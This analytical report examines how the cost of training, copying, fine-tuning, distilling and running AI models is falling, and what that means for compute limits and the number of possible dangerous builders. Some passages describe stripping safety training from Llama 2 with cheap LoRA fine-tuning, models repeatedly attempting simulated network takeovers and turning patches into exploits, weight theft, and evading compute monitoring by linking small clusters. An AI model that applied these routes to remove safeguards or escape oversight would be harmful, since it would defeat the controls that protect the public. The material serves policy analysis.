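Better methods also reduce the text needed to reach an existing capability. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use less than a trillion tokens, a tiny fraction of the public supply.

Data can still keep catch-up costs high when only its owner has it, as with unpublished laboratory results or tasks that a supplier sells to only one company. A follower would have to recreate the data, steal it, or learn some of its content from the outputs of a model trained on it.

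## What does it cost to copy, adapt or run a model that already exists?

A finished model is a file of numbers, so someone who copies it avoids nearly all of the developer's spending on chips, algorithms and data.

### Copying the file

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Most of them take up four bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. The whole download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot's earlier K2.5 takes up about 600 gigabytes, according to a forum comment on *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*.

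K3 takes three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. It fits on a two-terabyte hard drive, which costs one or two hundred dollars. If training K3 cost as much as the $200 million reference run, the drive is about a million times cheaper than the training.

Copying a closed model would cost just as little, but a thief would first have to break into the developer's systems. The cost of breaking in depends on the developer's security, so it could rise even as chips and algorithms get cheaper. A large file is also a little harder to steal. If the servers that hold the parameters could together send out only one gigabyte an hour, stealing a file as large as K3's would take more than two months.

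### How long until there is a model to copy

Copying is possible only after someone has published a model with the desired capability. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

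Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI (2026) later rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

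Two other estimates cover only the skills needed for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry published the other in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date | Subject of the tests | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General (Epoch AI) | Average of leaders | 3 |
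| May 2026 | General (Epoch AI) | Average of leaders | 4 |
| May 2026 | General (Digital Watch) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| July 2026 | General (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | Cyberattacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Cyberattacks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

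The shortest estimates of the lag are probably too low. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months, or eight points on its capability index, and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. All these estimates also count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months by then.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the best closed and best open models has widened on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best closed model led by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In terms of votes, the best closed model would have won about 73% of direct comparisons with the best open one in May 2023, 51% in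 August 2024 and 57% in March 2026.

The Stanford data end before the release of Kimi K3. The time by which open models trail the frontier shows no clear trend. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. For cyberattack capabilities, AISI found that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk. So open models have kept pace as the frontier has advanced, and a free model usually matches a frontier model within a year of its release.

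### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning even a very large model can take little computation. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, 104 billion, for each token. At six operations per active parameter and token, training K3 on 2,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each takes

6 × 104 billion × 10 million = 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At the price of the reference run, that costs about $12. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program also stores a record of each parameter's recent adjustments. For K3 that is 45 terabytes, as much memory as 560 H100s have.

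Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoids most of this. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million parameters. Its correction is the product of a 10,000 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 10,000 matrix, which together have only 320,000. Only the correction's parameters need the additional memory, so fine-tuning a model takes little more hardware than running it.

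Lermen and colleagues (2023) used this method to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using one chip. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters. AISI notes that people with access to a model's parameters can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Adding a broad new ability costs more. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on computation to turn its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, mostly through reinforcement learning. The final training run of V3 had cost $5.6 million, so the conversion added about 5% to that cost. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments.

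### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can be much smaller than its teacher. A different company can also train the student, as long as it can buy or download the teacher's answers.

The cheapest well-known example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at late-2026 rental prices. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. If these averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the training would cost about $3,000. Buying the answers at the price DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025 would cost another $9,000.

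The table combines science scores from Epoch AI with results that the developers reported. The mathematics contest is the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students.

| Model | Examples from a teacher | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 47% | 27% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 60% | 57% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 800,000 | 62% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | | 72% | 80% |

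DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47% on the mathematics contest, compared with 73% for the distilled model. The distilled model only had to imitate good ways of reasoning that the teacher had already learned through expensive training.

The $20 excludes the cost of pre-training the base model, Qwen2.5. Training on all 59,000 examples the s1 team had collected gave hardly better results than training on 1,000, which suggests that the examples mainly brought out abilities Qwen2.5 had already acquired from trillions of tokens of pre-training. A group without a good base model could not get the same result for $20.

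A student model seldom surpasses its teacher by imitation alone, because the teacher's answers include its mistakes and can't demonstrate skills it lacks. Further training on tasks with checkable answers can take the student beyond the teacher's level, but the group training it has to pay for those tasks and the computation.

Students can also seem better than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters who compared their answers with ChatGPT's judged them about as good. Targeted tests showed the students had picked up ChatGPT's style but closed almost none of the gap with it on tasks their training examples did not cover.

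Kimi K3 may be a recent case of the same problem. It comes close to the best closed models on many general benchmarks, but it did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved full control of the program, while the leading closed models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain this. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples. This is only a hypothesis, since a shortage of cybersecurity training tasks would have the same effect.

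Distilling a frontier model takes more answers than these small experiments used. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and $15 to $25 per million tokens, those answers would cost $1.2 to $2 million, less than 1% of the cost of the reference run. Developers can make distillation harder by closing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning.

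### Memory and speed

To run at a useful speed, a model needs enough fast memory to hold its parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K3's 1.56 terabytes require 20 of them, not counting the memory needed to process text. A user in the discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* estimates that it needs about 21. H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so running K3 in practice takes three servers, or 24 chips, which together rent for about $70 an hour. By comparison, the reference run uses 10,000 such chips for almost ten months.

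Compression reduces the hardware requirement further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of K3 that stores most of its parameters in 2.5 bits each and runs on a single server with eight H200s. Using fewer bits per parameter loses some information, so compression cannot go much further without making the model worse.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, limits the speed. For every token it writes, the chip has to read all the active parameters once. For a single conversation,

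tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

At half a byte per parameter, K3 reads 52 gigabytes for each token. The table gives the maximum speed when the model is split across several chips that take turns. Chips that read in parallel can go faster, but delays in passing data between chips reduce the speed.

| Model | Hardware | Bandwidth of each device | Highest speed |
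|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 H100s | 3,350 GB/s | 64 tokens per second |
| Kimi K3 | 16 DGX Sparks | 273 GB/s | 5 tokens per second |
| Kimi K3 | One solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 1 token every 7 seconds |
| 32 billion parameters, all active | One RTX 5090 | 1,790 GB/s | 110 tokens per second |

The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia with 128 gigabytes of memory, cost about $4,000 at its launch in 2025, so 16 would have cost about $64,000. A user in the same discussion calls using 16 of them the cheapest way to run K3. An ordinary computer could in principle run K3 with the parameters on a solid-state drive, but it would write fewer than 12,000 tokens a day. The cost of running a model therefore has no sharp minimum, since cheaper hardware can mostly still run it, but more slowly.

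Electricity adds little to the cost. The 24 H100s draw about 31 kilowatts with cooling, which costs $75 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $1,700 in rent. If they handle one conversation at 64 tokens per second, the electricity for a million tokens costs about $13. If they handle many conversations at once and work as efficiently as in the reference run, it costs about 2 cents, because the chips can read a parameter once and use it for many users' tokens. Electricity use could physically fall much further, since the 16-bit CMOS bound is about a thousand times more efficient still.

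### Models on a home computer

Graphics cards for video games are the cheapest widely available chips with fast memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one of these cards, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could on its own run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

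Scores from 2026 roughly agree. In February, Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which at four bits each take up about 18 of the card's 32 gigabytes. The model scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's record of the frontier lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 in mid-April, so the Qwen model was 10 to 11 months behind. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 90% interval for the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151.

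The lag in real use is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The Qwen score also comes from the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and a compressed copy run at home may do worse. Small models can hold only a limited number of facts, so they are least likely to keep up on tasks that depend on broad knowledge.

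The memory shortage has made the cards more expensive. But even at twice the 2025 price, a card would cost $5,000, which millions of people could afford.

### One copy and ten thousand copies

A person with one small machine can run the same model as a large organisation but get far less work out of it. Suppose an attack requires a model to write 10 million tokens. At 5 tokens per second, the cluster of DGX Sparks would take 23 days. A thousand such attacks, one after another, would take 63 years.

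Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 copies of the model at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. Together they write 43 billion tokens a day. At $0.35 per million tokens, the top of Ornn's range for rented chips in constant use, this costs $15,000 a day. K3 would cost more because it is larger than most open models. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the company's own price as $15 per million tokens, which would bring the bill to about $650,000 a day.

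The chips also have to be available. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips for serving K3 efficiently, though far fewer are enough to hold one copy. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power. If Moonshot could not run enough copies for its customers, a small group would struggle to run thousands in secret. Cloud providers can also notice and refuse a large order, but they cannot detect or stop someone running a model on a machine at home.

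A weak model can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 tried ten times to take over a simulated company network and succeeded once, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. If K3's chance is 10% each time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give more than 99%. The simulated network had no defenders. On a real network, defenders might notice the early failures and block later attempts.

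AISI estimates that, at list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the same network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Real attacks can cost more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An individual could pay for one such attack, and a group with $1 million could pay for a thousand if it found that many suitable flaws.

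## Would costs keep falling if investment or research slowed?

AI became cheaper while companies spent more and more on chips, researchers and data. Anyone who extends the price trend into the future also assumes that this spending will continue. If it stopped, costs might level off far above any physical limit.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This relationship, a learning curve, is also known as Wright's law:

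cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, and *B* and *w* are constants. If *w* is 0.34, each doubling lowers the cost by 21%. The usual explanation is that workers and managers improve a process by repeating it. The alternative is a trend in time, a general form of Moore's law:

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

In that case cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much anyone produces.

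The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes a trend in time with *m* = *wg*. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, by fitting them to the early part of each record and predicting the rest. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Cumulative production also smooths out yearly fluctuations, which makes the laws even harder to tell apart, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

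The forecasts diverge once production stops growing. The table shows what the $200 million reference run would cost after ten more years if algorithms did not change. It assumes that the cumulative production of AI chips has doubled every year while the cost of computation has fallen 30% a year. The last column also assumes that time and production each account for half of the past decline, measured in logarithms.

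| Chip production over the ten years | Time only | Production only | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | $5.6 million | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| Stays at its present level | $5.6 million | $80 million | $21 million |
| Stops, then restarts | $5.6 million | $200 million | $34 million |

The Second World War provides a rare test, because military orders rose and then fell for reasons that had little to do with price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give the example of Ford's M-20 armoured car in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the next spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. Using 152 monthly labour records and cost data on more than 500 products, they attribute about half of the average decline to experience with the product and half to a general trend over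 time. The effect of experience varied greatly between products.

The cost of rocket launches shows that a decline can stall for about two decades. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates that the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. After the United States ended the Apollo programme and retired its largest rocket, the cost rose slightly and then hardly changed until the early 1990s. It had fallen to $3,868 by 2025, so it had not reached its lowest possible level when it stalled.

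AI chips are less vulnerable to such a stall than rockets were, because makers of phones, cars and games also pay for better chips. A collapse in AI investment might even make computation cheaper at first by creating a surplus of used chips.

### What it takes to find a better algorithm

Finding better algorithms also depends on spending, because researchers usually test ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not go into a released model.

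In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments took and how fast their hardware was. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which would cost about $80 at late-2026 rental prices. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main steps, took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,200 at the same prices.

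Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they gave the same mathematical result more efficiently and needed no long training run to confirm it. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on computation. About half used no more computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2, an amount that would now cost a few thousand dollars. Also, about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on computation alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

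However, the computation needed for each innovation is rising. Excluding innovations that used almost none, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2 million. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true spending was higher. But researchers with less computation could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

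Counting innovations also treats a small improvement as equal to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The Transformer paper's experiments would have stayed within both of Barnett's limits. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the better balance with a training run of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, several hundred times the GPT-2 limit, though smaller runs had already suggested it.

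A public contest to train a small language model provides more direct evidence that researchers can make progress with little hardware. Contestants made training 31 times faster, and each official run used eight H100s. But they could draw on ideas from much larger laboratories, which a worldwide limit would also have restricted.

### Can researchers make up for missing computation?

Researchers with less computation can choose their experiments more carefully. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose computation and researchers contribute equally at first, and a company loses nine-tenths of its computation. Its effective research effort falls to 46% of the old level if σ is 2.58, but to 10% if σ is zero, because then researchers cannot replace computation at all.

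Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, obtained both of these values from the same data. They compared spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Their first model was

ln(*K* ÷ *H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w* ÷ *r*)

where *K* is research computation, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their pay and *r* is the price of computation. As computation became cheaper relative to staff, companies used much more of it per employee, which gave the estimate of 2.58.

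The second model assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

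The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation at every company in every year. That assumption, based on one news report about OpenAI, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both economists co-wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the results inconclusive.

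A limit on computation would not necessarily stop research, even if σ were zero. In the second model, the number of experiments is research computation divided by the computation used in a frontier training run. If a limit cut both to a tenth, researchers could run as many frontier-scale experiments as before, though the frontier models would be smaller.

### Progress on a fixed budget

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show what would follow if experimental computation were the only input that mattered. They use the same standard equation as Tadepalli, with experimental computation, *E*, as the research effort:

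d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency. As before, β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much additional effort helps. Over time, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so if computation grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too.

Suppose β and λ are both 1, and that experimental computation and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. If computation kept tripling every year, better algorithms would cut the cost of the reference run from $200 million to about $3,400 in ten years. If it tripled every two years instead, the run would cost about $400,000 after ten years. If computation stayed constant, efficiency would improve only 12-fold over the decade, and the run would still cost $17 million. Its cost would keep falling, but would take about 90,000 years to reach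 the price of a laptop.

AI systems that do research could keep progress going without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such systems would sustain an acceleration if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That works out to 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. In a test by METR, AI agents that tried to speed up the small-model contest made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

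These estimates may already be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI labour has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress.

Researchers also disagree about whether they could find useful methods without ever-larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growth in computation, rather than the passage of time, may explain most past gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the equation

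capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training computation. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms have no effect until training runs grow. But they also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because large runs were what they had. Under a lasting limit, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in small ones.

A limit on computation would slow progress at the frontier, but it could help a small group trying to match an existing capability. It would therefore do less to keep catch-up costs from falling than to slow the development of more capable models.

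### Holding costs up by policy

Governments could try to keep training expensive on purpose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they might do this and how they could lose the chance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development. In his plan, states would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. They would also restrict research into more capable AI or into training across scattered computers, and check each other's compliance.

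The limits on research matter because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. If the rules leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, the largest such group could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, 1/500 of the compute used in the reference run. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to close that gap.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP required | Years until 16 chips are enough |
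|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | 29 |
| 1.7-fold | 12 |
| 3-fold | 6 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 |

Barnett cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold for recent progress. Patel and Han estimate a 1.24-fold rate for better methods alone, without better data. If limits on research slowed progress from 3-fold to 1.24-fold, the rules on chips would last for decades instead of years.

A group could also evade the limit by linking small clusters. If 500 groups of 16 chips could train a model together over the internet without losing efficiency, they would finish the reference run in a year. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for suspicious data traffic, but Barnett thinks a competent adversary might avoid detection.

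He lists 15 developments that would weaken or defeat the plan and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new ways of training or of using more inference; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training across many small clusters; failure of the limits on research; economic and public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
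| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

### Could such limits work?

The best argument that limits on AI computing power could be enforced is that few companies make advanced chips, the memory they need or the machines that print the chips. Inspectors could track new chips from a handful of factories, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips already sold. Most existing AI computing power is also in large data centres.

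Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with access to these sites could start counting chips immediately. They also propose connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Many of their other mechanisms would take years to develop. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let rivals check that they were off, but they would lose the use of existing AI.

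The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small. Barnett suggests that inspectors could interview them regularly, and that a government would struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret project without anyone noticing. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deeply distrusting each other.

Enforcing limits on research would still be much harder than counting chips. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations, so inspectors could not rely on looking for large computers to detect forbidden work. They would have to monitor people and their ideas, including at secret military laboratories. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would accomplish little.

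The chips already sold are another weakness. Buyers had acquired more than four million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of them, anyone who could gather or link those 40,000 chips could complete the reference run in about ten weeks. Chips for other uses would also keep improving, and the wartime data suggest that much of a product's progress can come from outside its own production. If an ordinary graphics card became powerful enough to train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor home computers.

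Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he recommends acting before they become clear. Governments could start by tracking existing chips and encouraging small customers to rent computation remotely instead of buying hardware. These steps would make AI development easier to restrict later without stopping it.

### A floor that needs upkeep

Policy can raise the price of each operation in a training run by restricting the supply of chips. Because chips eventually fail, a long enough restriction would also shrink the untracked stock. But policy cannot raise the other part of the training cost, the number of operations that a published method needs. Even if a government banned the use of the Transformer, for example, people would still know how it works.

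Limits on research could at best slow the fall in the number of operations needed. If better methods cut that number 1.24-fold a year and the price of an operation stayed the same, the computing cost of the reference run would still fall from $200 million to $23 million in ten years. If the agreement then collapsed, costs could drop quickly, because developers could immediately use any methods that others had found in secret and any improvements in ordinary chips.

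A cost floor set by policy lasts only while states maintain it, and its height depends on when they start. If better algorithms had already cut the cost of the reference run to $1 million, an agreement could raise that cost again only by making computation more expensive. If a dangerous model were already available to download, the agreement would have to control the much smaller computers that can run it.

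## How many actors could eventually build a dangerous system?

As the cost of training falls, it comes within reach of one budget after another, from the largest companies down to individuals. How long a builder has to wait depends on the cost today, *C*, the builder's budget, *B*, and the factor *g* by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *g*^*t*, which equals the budget when

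*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

### Waiting times

For a builder with $10,000 to afford the $200 million reference run, its cost has to fall 20,000-fold. If only hardware improves, at its recent rate of about 1.5-fold a year, that takes 24 years. If better algorithms also cut the number of operations threefold a year, the combined rate is 4.5-fold and the wait is about six and a half years. If they cut it 60-fold a year, as recent catch-up models suggest, the combined rate is 90-fold and the wait is just over two years.

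Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, so the reference run is only a stand-in. The wait grows with the logarithm of the computation required, which limits the effect of an error in that estimate. A system that needed 100 times as much computation would add one year to the wait at the 90-fold rate, three years at the 4.5-fold rate, and 11 years on hardware gains alone.

Past spending gives a rough idea of who could pay for a training run. Scharre (2024) estimates in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that private companies could spend at most tens of billions of dollars on one. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million, according to Pilz and colleagues, and the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million. Scharre puts the cost of the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the start-up Stability AI, at $600,000.

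| Budget | Who might have it | A model that cost about this much | Wait at 1.5-fold a year | Wait at 4.5-fold | Wait at 90-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Largest technology companies, richest states | | None | None | None |
| $100 million | Other large companies, most states | GPT-4 | 1.7 years | 6 months | 2 months |
| $5 million | Start-ups, small states, well-funded universities | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
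| $600,000 | Small companies, university research groups | Stable Diffusion | 14 years | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| $10,000 | Small groups, individuals with savings | | 24 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| $1,000 | Many individuals in rich countries | | 30 years | 8 years | 2.7 years |

The groups are approximate, since one start-up's spending does not show what others could afford.

These waits assume that costs keep falling. If algorithms stopped improving today and hardware became only 100 times better, the cost of the reference run would never fall below $2 million. Start-ups and nearly all states could pay that, but the builders in the last three rows never could. This minimum depends heavily on when algorithms stop improving. If they first improved threefold a year for about four more years, it would be about $20,000.

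A made-up example shows how much that difference could matter. Suppose 1,000 organisations could spend $200 million on one project, and each tenfold drop in cost multiplies the number of possible builders by ten. Then 100,000 could afford a $2 million project and 10 million could afford a $20,000 one. If one in a million possible builders wanted to cause mass harm, a cost floor of $20,000 would leave about ten malicious builders. With a floor of $2 million, the expected number would be 0.1, so there would probably be none.

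The share of builders who want a dangerous capability may also rise as the cost falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who acquire a capability only if they value it more than it costs. An actor with a weak motive would not pay $2 million but might pay $20,000.

### Two projections

In March 2024, Scharre projected that training a model to match GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026, down from an estimated $50 million in 2022. He assumed that the computation needed for a given capability would halve every 8.4 months and that chip price-performance would double every 2.1 years, which together would cut the cost of training by a factor of 3.7 each year.

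The 2024 figure was about right, since DeepSeek-V3, from the end of that year, scored above the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks at a similar cost. The 2026 figure now looks too high, because Magic spent about twice that amount to match the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the resulting model is far stronger than GPT-4.

Scharre also expected a frontier training run to cost $1.5 billion in 2026 if spending kept growing at the same rate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for that year's models. If those estimates are right, the first model to reach a given level of capability and the later models that match it both cost less than he projected.

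*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) similarly projects the cost of running AI. It assumes that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold and algorithms for running models improve threefold, and it rounds the combined gain down to fourfold. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

This projection covers a fixed amount of work by existing models, so it does not show when an individual could train one. It matters for danger because some results take a great deal of inference. Genewein and colleagues hope that it will become cheap to run projects like one in which AI found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. The same search would be useful to an attacker. Genewein and colleagues caution that costs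 may fall less than projected if useful work comes to require much larger models.

### What a budget leaves out

Building a working model takes skill as well as money. Pilz and colleagues note that large-scale training is a difficult engineering task that requires talented researchers, and many of the organisations that could pay $2 million don't employ any. AI may supply some of the missing skill. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

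Secrecy can lengthen the wait too. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that improvements in algorithms now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Outsiders may therefore progress more slowly than the leaders. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest that algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year. If a small builder's algorithms improved only that fast, the wait for a $10,000 run would be nine and a half years instead of six and a half.

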